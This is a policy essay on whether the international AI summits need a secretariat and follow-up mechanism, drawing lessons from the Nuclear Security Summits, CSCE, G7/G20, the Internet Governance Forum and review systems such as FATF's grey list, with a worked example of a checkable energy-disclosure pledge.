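The companies that sign voluntary commitments first may have the least to change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration. Those that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed two months later, although both groups had more than 15 months to prepare. The researchers suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business practices. If so, a simple comparison of signatories with other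 companies would make the promises look more effective than they were.

Comparing governments inside and outside the G20 does not suggest that the summit made a difference. Every UN member, whether or not it belonged to the G20, joined the consensus on the General Assembly's AI resolution. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, which are outside the G20, joined Argentina in adopting the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Argentina's seminar took place ten days after the summit and was the third in its series, so its organisers had almost certainly planned it beforehand. None of this shows that the G20 promise had no effect on Argentina, but someone unaware of the promise could have expected most of the same actions.

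The AI summits will be harder to study in this way as more governments endorse their texts. When 90 countries sign, including the United States and China, the countries that don't sign are mostly too different from them to compare. The Paris statement is easier to study because the United States and Britain refused to sign it, while similar countries such as Canada and Germany signed. A researcher could check whether the signatories then did more than Britain on a subject in the statement, such as measuring AI's energy use. The researcher would need to know what each government was already doing in January 2025, but nobody at the summit was responsible for recording that.

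## What became of other summit processes that began without a secretariat

Governments have kept other series of meetings going for years without a secretariat, and some organisations with permanent staff have achieved very little. Still, keeping a record of what each government was already doing is an obvious job for a secretariat. The histories of the Nuclear Security Summits, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the G7 and G20, and the Internet Governance Forum give a rough idea of how much difference staff make. The Internet Governance Forum is a useful comparison with the others because it has a small staff.

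### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009 President Obama called for an international effort to secure the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*. He wanted to keep terrorists from getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

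In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Holgate describes how she designed the series for the White House, starting in August 2009 with a thin file. Her team invited about 50 countries, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. The summits stayed outside the UN because Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion and her team hoped to avoid the usual difficulties of UN negotiations. Experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but governments lacked the political will to pay for it, so the team wanted presidents and prime ministers to attend in person.

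The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits encouraged each leader to bring a national pledge, known as a "house gift". A government might promise to return its weapons-usable material to the country that had supplied it. American embassies pressed for pledges beforehand, and officials sometimes offered technical help. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets" (Davenport, 2018, *The Nuclear Security Summits*). Only the countries joining a gift basket had to agree to it, so others could not block it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts*, a later initiative on global health copied the method.

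No common office tracked the pledges made at the nuclear security summits. Governments reported on their own pledges at each later summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, and outside groups checked what they could. Using public documents, the Arms Control Association and Partnership for Global Security (2012) found that governments had completed about 80% of the 60 or more national pledges from the first summit within two years. Governments had probably planned some of these actions anyway. But removing uranium from a country is a more demanding test than publishing a policy, and Neakrase's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026) reports that fifteen countries gave up all their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material.

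The series did well without a secretariat for six years. It had one subject, a president who cared about it, and a practice of asking leaders what they had done since the last meeting.

### After the nuclear summits

Leaders chose to end the Nuclear Security Summit process "in this format" and adopted voluntary action plans for five bodies that would carry on the work (White House, *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué*, 2016). The most important was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The others were the UN, INTERPOL and two groups of countries that work against nuclear terrorism and the spread of weapons. Twenty-nine countries also set up a Contact Group of senior officials (Reif and Horner, *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, 2016), which was to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference (World Nuclear News, *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*).

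The IAEA had the permanent staff and regular budget that the summits lacked, but these were not enough to keep the work going after the handover. Almost four years later, Roth and Bunn concluded in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that the five bodies had not filled any substantial part of the summits' role. Most of the plans endorsed work already under way. Annual spending by the IAEA's nuclear security division fell from €38 million at the end of the summits to €24 million two years later. When ministers met at the agency in December 2016, they read out five-minute statements and made no major new commitments.

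Selective invitations caused some of the problems with the nuclear security summits. Some IAEA members that had not been invited did not want summit decisions to drive the agency's programme, so the IAEA found it hard to pursue ideas that came from the summits. Russia stayed away from the last summit, and President Putin complained that the organisers had invited it to help draft only one of the five plans. The plan for INTERPOL fared better. Its drafters had worked closely with the organisation, and INTERPOL's staff later used it to guide their work.

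Interest has faded further since. The Contact Group went dormant during the pandemic, and in 2024 governments at the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Neakrase counts only two countries that have given up their weapons-usable material since 2016. The drop from fifteen to two probably exaggerates the effect of ending the summits, because countries with small or unwanted stocks had good reason to give theirs up first. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also distracted governments. Still, Holgate says diplomats at the IAEA have not carried on the consensus their leaders reached.

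Some of the nuclear security summits' work has lasted, in projects led by a named country or backed by a treaty. Belgium and the United States still lead a joint pledge on threats from insiders, and more than 50 countries sent people to a meeting on it in 2024. Britain leads a pledge on transport, and Norway leads one on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. The summits also sped up ratification of an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which entered into force in May 2016. Its parties agreed on a substantial text in 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and will meet again in 2027.

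This history is a problem for proposals to move the AI summits' work to the UN, because the nuclear summits' organisers tried much the same thing. An important difference is that the General Assembly itself created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so no UN member can complain that outsiders imposed it. Members would be more likely to make that complaint if a core group of sixteen governments drew up a plan for the most advanced AI and then asked the UN to carry it out.

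### The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe

In August 1975 the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every state in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political text covering borders, military confidence-building, trade, science and human rights. They did not found an organisation. Every country had an equal voice and a veto, according to the OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*.

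The CSCE governments had argued over how permanent the process should be, and compromised on a short closing chapter of the Final Act, *Follow-up to the Conference*. They agreed to continue the process and hold the first follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977, where officials would exchange views on how governments had carried out the Final Act and decide what further meetings to hold. Participating countries would take turns as host, and each host would supply a technical secretariat for its own meeting. Finland kept the original text of the Final Act in its archives.

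The early Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was formally organised much like the AI summits. The host provided the staff, and there was no central office. But the CSCE governments had also agreed on the purpose of the next meeting. The Helsinki Final Act set the agenda, so the host of the Belgrade meeting could not replace human rights with a subject it preferred.

The CSCE process moved slowly. The Belgrade meeting ended in March 1978, and the next, in Madrid, opened in November 1980 and lasted almost three years, according to a chronology from the National Defense University in Washington. The gap between the New Delhi and Geneva AI summits is 16 months, about half the gap between Belgrade and Madrid. In January 1989, at the end of a third follow-up meeting in Vienna, governments fixed dates for human rights conferences in Paris, Copenhagen and Moscow and for the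 next main meeting, in Helsinki in March 1992. An annex to the CSCE text set out the agenda and timetable of the human rights conferences.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) gained a permanent staff only in November 1990, as the Cold War was ending. The Charter of Paris established a secretariat in Prague, and the CSCE's *Supplementary Document to Give Effect to Certain Provisions* (1990) set out its size and duties. A director, three officers and some support staff organised meetings, kept an archive and circulated documents. A conflict prevention centre had a director and two officers, and an office for free elections had a director and one officer, making nine senior posts across the three institutions.

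The arrangement shows one way to settle some questions that Velasco and colleagues leave open about a small unit for the AI summits. Governments lent the directors and officers and kept paying them. The directors served three years and could not be reappointed. Host countries provided the buildings, and all the members shared the running costs on a fixed scale. France, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States paid 9.1% each, Switzerland 2.1% and Liechtenstein 0.2%.

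In 1995 the conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Perrin de Brichambaut (2026), the OSCE's secretary general from 2005 to 2011, describes the Charter of Paris as both the end of the Cold War in Europe and the start of a complex period of building new arrangements.

The CSCE had no secretariat for its first fifteen years, so a secretariat can't explain why the process survived that long. The effect of the one it then created is hard to judge because the Soviet bloc collapsed at about the same time. The new secretariat did not give governments control over events. Yugoslavia chaired the first meetings of the Committee of Senior Officials and of the new conflict centre's committee in the winter of 1990–91, and by the following summer it was at war. An office a few months old with three senior staff could hardly have prevented the war.

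### The G7 and G20

The leaders of six industrial democracies met near Paris in November 1975, and Canada joined the next year to make the G7. G20 leaders first met in 2008, during the financial crisis. Both groups have a fixed membership and a rotating presidency, but no founding treaty or permanent staff.

Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, hold these groups together. Holgate borrowed the practice for the nuclear summits. She says a sherpa must be able to speak for the leader and get ministries at home to deliver what the leader promises. Since the sherpas meet several times a year and know one another, much of the groups' institutional memory is spread among the members' own officials. In the G20, the troika of successive hosts also provides continuity.

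The G7 and G20 also borrow staff from the OECD. The OECD runs the company reports for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and G20 leaders took up its AI principles in 2019, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses. It is therefore a little misleading to say that the two groups manage without a secretariat, although neither has one of its own.

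The Global Partnership, one of the G7's oldest projects, began in 2002, when the G8, as the group was called while Russia belonged to it, promised to spend $20 billion over ten years on destroying or securing weapons of mass destruction and the materials used to make them. The members renewed it in 2011 and extended it beyond Russia and Ukraine, where most of the early work had been. Roth and Bunn found that it was still planning tens of millions of dollars of nuclear security projects after 2016, with an improved format for reporting on each one. The project had its own money and a working group, so it didn't depend on the interest of any one host. The Hiroshima process has the OECD's support, yet G7 leaders passed over it in June 2026, so the group can keep meeting while individual projects lose its attention.

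The other G8 members expelled Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, which removed the group's most serious rivalry. The group could then continue, but Roth and Bunn point out that the Global Partnership had lost the country with the largest nuclear stockpiles. AI summits without either China or the United States would similarly be easier to run but much less useful.

The AI summits could not simply rely on OECD staff as the G7 has. DENIC reports that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, regard the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD houses, as an instrument of Western states. Many of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration might feel the same about OECD staff. But the OECD works for the G20, whose members include China, India and Brazil, so such objections don't always rule it out.

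### The Internet Governance Forum

The UN Secretary-General set up the Internet Governance Forum after a UN summit on the information society in 2005. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups meet there every year to discuss internet policy but do not negotiate agreements. The forum has a small secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. An advisory group, which now has 40 members from all these communities, plans the programme. For its first twenty years the forum had a temporary mandate, which the General Assembly renewed for five years in 2010 and for ten years in 2015.

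On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent. Its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) kept the forum's secretariat in the same department, with "appropriate staffing and resources", but did not specify how much. It invited the Secretary-General to propose, during the session that ended in September 2026, a way to fund the forum sustainably. It also asked the forum to report every year on its progress in improving its work.

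The hardest argument was over the role of governments in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Some wanted a separate segment for governments, but others feared this would turn an open forum into a negotiating body. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that the two sides settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* calls the permanent mandate "a significant victory", though the society has long supported the forum's open model.

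The forum has done a good deal of planning since it became permanent. Experts met in New York in April 2026 and made 68 recommendations, including a multi-year plan and results that policymakers could use more easily. The organisers received more than 60 proposals and chose AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure as the subjects of four new working networks. The forum has therefore moved towards AI just as the AI summits have moved away from their original subject, but it changed its agenda deliberately, after an open call for proposals.

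The next meeting is in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Kenya, the host, suggested the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", and the advisory group went through it word by word. Some members thought "governing" sounded too much like governments, and others wondered whether "intelligence" meant they should invite the CIA. The Swiss government settled its theme for 2027 without such trouble, but a host that has to persuade 40 people can't easily drop something the others care about.

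The Internet Governance Forum has lasted, and people have set up more than 170 national, regional and youth versions of it. Governments that disagree about internet policy can keep coming because nobody has to sign anything, but the lack of signed agreements also makes it difficult to tell what the forum has changed and whether the meetings are worth having.

### Organisations that survive without doing much

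An organisation can keep its offices open long after it has stopped making progress. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations that had a secretariat, covering 1948 to 2013. All aimed at free trade among their members, so she could judge them by the same standard.

For each year she estimated how much the members should have traded, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a shared border or language. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as expected. If it was active but its members traded less, she called it a zombie. If a standard yearbook listed it as inactive, or not at all, she counted it as dead. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% zombies and about 10% dead.

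The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, had a treaty and a rotating presidency. But in 1994 Libya refused to take its turn, and the members did not meet in full again for 18 years. The AI summits, which rely on volunteers to host, have announced hosts only as far as 2028.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive when their staff could act independently and when the secretariat was in a city where capable people want to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for serving there. The Caribbean Community, for example, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, and a report it commissioned found that the office no longer attracted the best candidates. A secretariat in Geneva would not have that problem, but independence would be harder to obtain. Gray rated independence from 0, for no institutions above the member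 states, to 5, for institutions that make the main decisions. The small unit that Velasco and colleagues want for the AI summits would at most gather information and advise, which would rate a 2.

These results do not show that having no staff is just as good, because every organisation in the sample had a secretariat. Trade is also a crude measure, since two countries may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can affect. Gray accepts that some organisations do well without a bureaucracy when their members mainly need to coordinate. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later policy brief, adds that a stagnant organisation may still be worth keeping, because continued meetings preserve its memory and legal authority until politics changes.

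*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) covers a longer period, and its findings are more favourable to permanent structures. It traced 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 had ended by 2016. Wars and other outside shocks were a leading immediate cause. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were most likely to end. The AI summits are only three years old and have no central structure, but they have many participants. However, the figures cover only bodies with a charter and some permanent administration, so they may not apply to a summit series. They also count mergers as endings, although a merger isn't always a failure.

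### Which conditions the AI summits share

| Process | Subject | Rivalry among members | Money | Who followed up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | Narrow | Moderate; Russia left before the last one | Hosts; some American technical help | Each government reported on its own pledges | Ended as planned after six years; interest then faded |
| CSCE before 1990 | Very broad, but written down | Severe | Hosts; agreed shares of common costs | All the governments together | Lasted 15 years, then gained a staff |
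| G7 and G20 | Broad; varies with the host | Low in the G7 since 2014, higher in the G20 | Hosts; the OECD for some work | Sherpas, the OECD and, in the G20, a troika | Still meeting |
| Internet Governance Forum | Broad, within digital policy | Considerable, but nothing to negotiate | Long-term funding unsettled in 2025 | A UN secretariat | Permanent since December 2025 |
| AI summits | Broad; not written down | Severe between the United States and China | Hosts and sponsors | Nobody | Fifth summit due in June 2027 |

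Four chosen cases can suggest a cause but can't prove one. Only the nuclear and European processes gained permanent staff, and both did so at about the same time as a larger political change. The nuclear work passed to the IAEA months before Obama left office, and the CSCE gained its secretariat as the Cold War ended. All four cases are also famous, and historians are much less likely to have written about a series that governments abandoned after one or two meetings. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same complaint about research on formal organisations, which has concentrated on the ones that lasted.

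Subject to that caution, the European case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a broad agenda ruins a summit series. The Helsinki Final Act covered subjects ranging from troop movements to working conditions for journalists. Governments could keep track of them because they had written them down and returned to the same text each time. The AI summits' agenda is no broader, but each host draws it up from scratch. This suggests a rather different case for a fixed scope from the one Velasco and colleagues make, since a long list of subjects might work if it stayed the same from one summit to the next.

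The CSCE also survived rivalry between its two blocs, which were more hostile than the United States and China are now, because each had something to lose by leaving. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted human rights promises that they could keep raising. It is less clear what the United States would lose if it stopped attending the AI summits, because it has founded Pax Silica for the matters it cares about most and opened its own channel to Beijing for AI incidents.

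Money seems to matter less than one might expect. None of these processes ended for lack of money, and the CSCE's first secretariat was tiny. Money did matter for particular projects. The G8's partnership on weapons had billions in funding and continued through several changes of host, whereas the IAEA's nuclear security division had less to spend after leaders stopped meeting.

The nuclear summits had an advantage over the AI summits because experts already knew how to guard uranium, and leaders only had to decide to do it. Nobody yet knows how to control the most capable AI systems reliably, so a president who wanted to make a generous pledge on this in Geneva would struggle to find one that was certain to work. Pledges to fund research or to open a model to outside testers would be closer to the nuclear pledges, since people already know how to carry them out.

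The longer-lasting processes, with or without an office of their own, had people whose work continued after the meeting and who had to face their counterparts again. The AI summits have part of this. Their next two hosts are known, and many of the same officials attend each time. But governments have no agreed business to resume when they meet in Geneva, and no time set aside to review what happened to the promises made in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The 35 governments in Helsinki provided for both, without hiring staff, in a few paragraphs at the end of a declaration.

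Whether the AI summits also need staff depends on why their work has lapsed. Gray's later brief distinguishes organisations whose members have lost interest from those that lack the capacity to do what their members want. The Seoul plan for risk thresholds may have lapsed because members lost interest, and staff could have done very little about that. The Paris projects on energy and jobs look more like cases of missing capacity, where staff could have helped a good deal.

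## How a declaration on AI could be made checkable

Staff can follow up a promise only if its wording makes clear what to look for. Most of the New Delhi declaration is not that clear, so a secretariat would find little in it to check. In other fields, governments have set up accountability mechanisms, in which someone reports on a promise, someone checks the report, and failure to keep the promise has a consequence. The mechanisms for money laundering, climate, human rights and open government vary widely in strictness.

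### Public lists for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries and a few other governments founded it in 1989. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse described it as a club of 39 countries with no standing charter and no legally binding authority, so its legal basis is not much more formal than that of the AI summits. But it has a secretariat at the OECD in Paris and detailed written standards, which most other countries have agreed to follow through regional bodies.

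In a FATF review, experts, many of them officials from other governments, compare a country's laws with the standards and then visit the country to check whether regulators and banks apply them. They give the country one of four ratings on each standard, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately rate how well its system works. The country can comment on the draft before FATF's members discuss the report and publish it.

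A country with enough failing ratings automatically becomes a candidate for public listing. If it doesn't improve enough in the time allowed, FATF adds it to the list of countries under "increased monitoring", better known as the *grey list* (FATF, 2026). The country must commit to an action plan with deadlines, and comes off the list once it has completed the plan and visiting experts have confirmed this. At its June plenary, FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the list and removed Algeria and Namibia.

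FATF does not fine anyone, and Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks punish the countries it lists. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to screen risky customers, and a country's place on the list is easy to include in a risk model. Payments to and from a listed country therefore become slower and more expensive, and its banks start asking their own government for stricter rules. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad did much of this lobbying. FATF began the present lists in February 2010. About 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had them some six years later. Morse concludes that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws.

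Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that banks react as Morse's market explanation describes. Banks have to consult many other lists and can buy detailed profiles of individual customers from private firms, so the FATF list may add little to what they know. However, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an April 2026 study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds that listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list.

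The newer study measured what happened on the exact date FATF published each list, which makes it harder to blame the fall on problems the country already had. But the dispute may matter less than it seems, because a finance minister who believes that listing will be expensive has a reason to change the law, whatever the true cost.

Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. FATF has started a new round of reviews that puts more weight on results, and it adopted the first two reports from this round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

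The lists may not be fair. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, criticise the assumption that FATF's process is infallible and complain that few researchers have studied its politics and biases, which matter most to developing countries. However, having powerful allies does not fully protect a country from being listed. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, notes that at least eighteen official allies of the United States have been on the grey list. FATF even threatened to suspend Turkey, one of its own members, before Turkey changed its laws.

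### Climate reports without penalties

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each government sets its own climate target. It is legally required to submit a target and report on it, but not to reach it.

Every two years, governments report their country's greenhouse gas emissions and its progress towards its target, measured with indicators they choose themselves. Rich countries also report the money they have given to poorer ones. Experts nominated by governments check whether each report is complete and follows the rules, and the UN climate secretariat publishes their findings. Other governments can then ask questions in an open session.

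The experts may not comment on whether a target is ambitious enough. Reviews must also be "non-punitive", a word governments insisted on. A committee can take up cases where a government submits no target or no report, but it cannot impose a penalty. A government that honestly reports a missed target faces, at most, difficult questions.

The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and fewer than half of the governments filed on time. Some of the rest had an excuse, since the poorest countries and small island states may report when they are able to. It is too early to measure the reports' effect on emissions. Romain Weikmans, Harro van Asselt and Timmons Roberts argued in *Transparency Requirements under the Paris Agreement* (2020) that the reports were unlikely by themselves to make governments adopt tougher targets.

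### Governments questioning governments on human rights

The UN Human Rights Council has run the Universal Periodic Review since 2008, and every UN member goes through it about once every five years. Before each review, the other governments receive three documents: the country's own report, a collection of findings by UN bodies, and a summary of civil society submissions.

The review is a three-and-a-half-hour meeting in Geneva. Any government can speak, usually for a minute or two, and make recommendations. The country under review then says which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", meaning that it declines them. The Council publishes the results, and at the next review governments can ask what the country has done since.

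*Beyond Promises* (2014), by the Geneva organisation UPR Info, found that about halfway to the next review, governments had acted at least partly on 48% of the recommendations. That is respectable for a process without penalties, but the figure is based on reports from governments and civil society groups, and governments may have planned some of the actions anyway.

*The Relational Politics of Shame* (Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, 2018) found that governments criticise their strategic partners more gently when reviewing them. But it also found that countries are more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner, so a mild question from an ally may achieve more than a harsh one from a rival.

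For years almost every government attended its review. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but attended that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025.

### Paid researchers for open government

Eight governments, including Brazil, Britain and the United States, founded the Open Government Partnership in 2011, and more than 70 countries now belong. Each member works with civil society groups to write an action plan, usually covering two years. The plan might promise to publish government contracts or the names of companies' real owners. It lists a ministry and dated milestones for each commitment, and the government posts evidence of progress online.

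The Open Government Partnership has a separate reviewing arm, the Independent Reporting Mechanism, whose researchers assess each government's plan twice and publish both assessments. At the start, they ask whether anyone could verify the commitments and how much would change if the government kept them. At the end, they ask what the government completed and what difference it made.

A government that breaks a promise made through the Open Government Partnership receives only a bad assessment, though it can lose its place for breaking the partnership's rules on participation. In 2016 the partnership suspended Azerbaijan over restrictions on civil society, and Hungary left while facing a similar complaint.

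The partnership's own study, *Vital Signs* (2021), found that plans tended to be more ambitious and have stronger early results when civil society had more say in them. The study doesn't show that the process caused the results, because governments that listen to outsiders may be more serious about reform anyway. But it suggests that outsiders can help draft plans without making them too demanding to carry out.

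### Seven parts of a checkable promise

For a reviewer to decide whether a government kept a promise, the promise needs a named actor, a specific act, a date and an indicator, which is a fixed way of measuring the result. If no actor is named, each ministry can say that the job belonged to another. If the act is not specific, the reviewer cannot tell which of the government's many activities count. A government can never fail to keep a promise that has no date, because it may still act tomorrow. Without an indicator, the reviewer and the government will argue over how much is enough.

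Drafters can put all of this into the text in an afternoon, but the remaining parts need people who keep working after the summit. Someone has to write a report to give the reviewer evidence, and the reviewer has to be someone else. Keeping the promise must also lead to a different result from breaking it, even if the only difference is a blank beside a country's name. The table shows how the four systems supply each part.

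| Part | FATF | Paris agreement | Universal Periodic Review | Open Government Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The country under review | Each government | The country under review | A named ministry |
| Act | To meet FATF's standards | To pursue its own target | To carry out the recommendations it accepted | To carry out its own plan |
| Date | Deadlines in the action plan | The target year | The next review | Milestones in the plan |
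| Indicator | Fixed ratings | Indicators the government selects | None fixed | Milestones and results |
| Report | Laws, data and a visit | The government's, every two years | The government's, with UN and civil society papers | Evidence posted online |
| Reviewer | Experts and other members | Experts, then other governments | Other governments | Paid researchers |
| Consequence | Public listing | Published findings and questions | Questions at the next review | Published assessment |

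Human rights reviews have the weakest indicators, so governments can argue for years over whether a recommendation such as "strengthen efforts against discrimination" has had any effect. FATF has the strictest, and is the only one of the four systems in which outsiders' reactions can cost a country a lot of money.

According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, AI companies participating in the New Delhi summit promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised findings on how people use AI. This promise is partly checkable because it specifies who must do what, and by when. Anyone can check by 22 June 2027 whether a company has published something, but there is no agreed measure of how much it must publish, and nobody is responsible for checking.

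### One sentence from New Delhi

In the declaration's section on resilience and efficiency, governments "underscore the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems", according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The subject is "we", meaning all the signatories together, although companies develop most AI systems. The sentence commits governments only to underscoring this importance, which they did by endorsing the text. It includes no deadline, indicator, reporting requirement, reviewer or consequence for failing to act.

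Governments cannot make companies' models efficient by declaration, but they buy a great deal of software. A checkable version could use that:

> Each endorsing government will name a responsible ministry by 30 September 2027. From 1 January 2028, every new civilian contract worth more than $1 million in which the central government buys an AI system will state how much electricity the system uses in an agreed test. At least 90% of such contracts signed in 2028 will contain this figure. The ministry will publish a list of the contracts by 31 March 2029, and reviewers will publish their findings by 31 May 2029. A government that misses the target or publishes no list will explain why in open session at the 2029 summit, and a public register will record the result.

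The new text is much longer, but it commits governments only to disclosure. A government could comply while buying the least efficient system on the market, as long as the contract states how inefficient it is. A target for electricity use would be closer to the declaration's aim, but electricity use also depends on how many people use a system, so a government might miss the target because its new service was popular. The advantage of the disclosure promise is that a ministry can keep it by its own efforts.

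An organization would also have to settle on the test by the end of 2027. The international network of government AI institutes would be a natural choice, since it already works on measurement.

### The same promise under three kinds of review

Suppose the Geneva summit adopts this text in June 2027. By the end of September, most governments have named a ministry. At the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, officials compare progress and find out which governments have not started. Contracts count until December, the lists appear in March 2029, and the findings appear in May.

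Suppose a government signs 90 contracts covered by the promise and 50 of them include the electricity figure, so its true score is 56%. The ministry knows about only 50 of the 90, the ones with "AI" in the title. The other 40 are for larger software packages that contain an AI system. Of the 50 it knows about, 45 include the figure, so a score based on those alone would be 90%.

With self-reporting, the ministry publishes a score of 45 out of 50, or 90%, and the register shows that the government met the target, even though nobody has lied. The register's staff can check that the list arrived and that the sum is right, but they have no way of knowing about the missing contracts, which a journalist might find.

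With peer review, three officials from other governments read the list. One of them, whose own government had the same problem, asks about software packages. The ministry looks again and finds 20 more contracts, only three of which include the figure, so the score falls to 48 out of 70, or 69%. This depends on a reviewer who knows what to ask and is willing to embarrass a colleague. Officials who expect their own country to be reviewed next may be gentle.

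With independent review, a researcher compares the ministry's list with the government's procurement records and finds all 90 contracts, so the published score is 56%. If the government keeps those records secret, the researcher may do no better than the other governments' officials. Reviewers could then ask suppliers for their own lists. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative has long used a similar method, comparing what oil and mining companies say they paid with what governments say they received.

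The cost of each version depends mainly on the reviewers' time. These rough estimates assume that a staff member costs 200,000 Swiss francs and works 220 days a year. Every version needs about two people for two years to collect reports, chase late ones and keep the register. With 90 countries and the EU taking part, there are 91 reports. Peer review takes three officials five days each per report, or 1,365 days in all. Independent review takes one researcher 20 days per report, or 1,820 days. The table leaves out the time ministries spend on their own lists, which is about the same in every version.

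| | Self-reporting | Peer review | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score in the example | 90% | 69% | 56% |
| Work over two years | 4 staff-years | About 10 staff-years | About 12 staff-years |
| Cost over two years | 0.8 million francs | 2.0 million francs | 2.5 million francs |
| Who pays the reviewers | No reviewers | Their own governments | A common fund or foundations |
| Likely refusals | Few, but many may never file | Governments that reject international oversight | The same, plus governments with secret contracts |

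ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the budget for the Geneva summit at nearly 6 million francs. Independent review of every government for two years would cost about two-fifths of that, and would still cost less than the summit if the estimate doubled. A summit with several promises would need more reviewers, but it could save money by checking a random third of the reports each time, without governments knowing in advance whose would be checked.

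The main obstacle is therefore government resistance, not money. The American government would probably object to reviewers appointed by any body that looked like global governance, and China to outsiders going through its contracts. Both might still agree, since they belong to FATF and have let foreign experts inspect their controls on money laundering. But they benefit from that system because each wants other countries to stop dirty money too, and neither has as strong a reason to care how much electricity another government's chatbot uses.

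A declaration that relied on self-reporting would get the most signatures. But as with the Hiroshima and Hamburg reports, the participants with the least progress to report might not submit anything, unless the register showed a blank beside their names.

### Proposals for Geneva

Several groups have asked Switzerland for similar measures. Hickok and colleagues call the lack of follow-up between summits an "accountability deficit". DFRLab also wants measurable indicators, but thinks the UN's Global Dialogue should develop them.

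In April 2026 GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace gave Swiss officials the findings of their consultation, which drew on a roundtable of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. Participants were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. The organisers recommended setting up a follow-up mechanism before the Geneva summit. Some respondents wanted a standing platform there, but the minimum was a plan for implementing and tracking the summit's results.

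The best part of this proposal is that the checking mechanism would be agreed before the declaration is finished. If governments know during drafting that someone will check whether they keep their commitments, they have a reason to name a responsible ministry and a deadline. Staff of a mechanism created afterwards would have to work with whatever wording the negotiators had agreed. The consultation did not settle who would do the checking or what would happen to a government that failed, and governments are most likely to resist those parts.

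Participants also wanted Geneva to produce toolkits, pilot projects and templates. These are easier to check than principles because it is possible to verify whether a toolkit exists on the promised date. A good indicator would count users, since a toolkit can exist without being used.

Participants in a May workshop that the Global Network Initiative helped to run wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews between summits, and some form of independent monitoring. They considered the Universal Periodic Review and the oil and mining initiative as models. The group from Asia suggested requiring anyone who proposes a summit session to name an owner and a review process for each commitment made there. The North American group preferred annual reviews with structured procedures, but accepted that a simple tracker might be easier to achieve first.

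That wish list covers six of the seven parts fairly well but lacks the seventh, a consequence, unless publicity counts as one. The Swiss government, which co-hosted the workshop, has said it wants continuity between summits, but the main decisions it announced in August did not include a follow-up mechanism.

Partnership on AI, a private non-profit with more than 150 partners, has meanwhile started work on tracking summit commitments. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. It said that the tracking should show "exactly where we stand on implementation". On 6 July, during the UN's Global Dialogue, Partnership on AI (2026) announced the tool for this, a Global AI Progress Hub, and an annual report called "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress".

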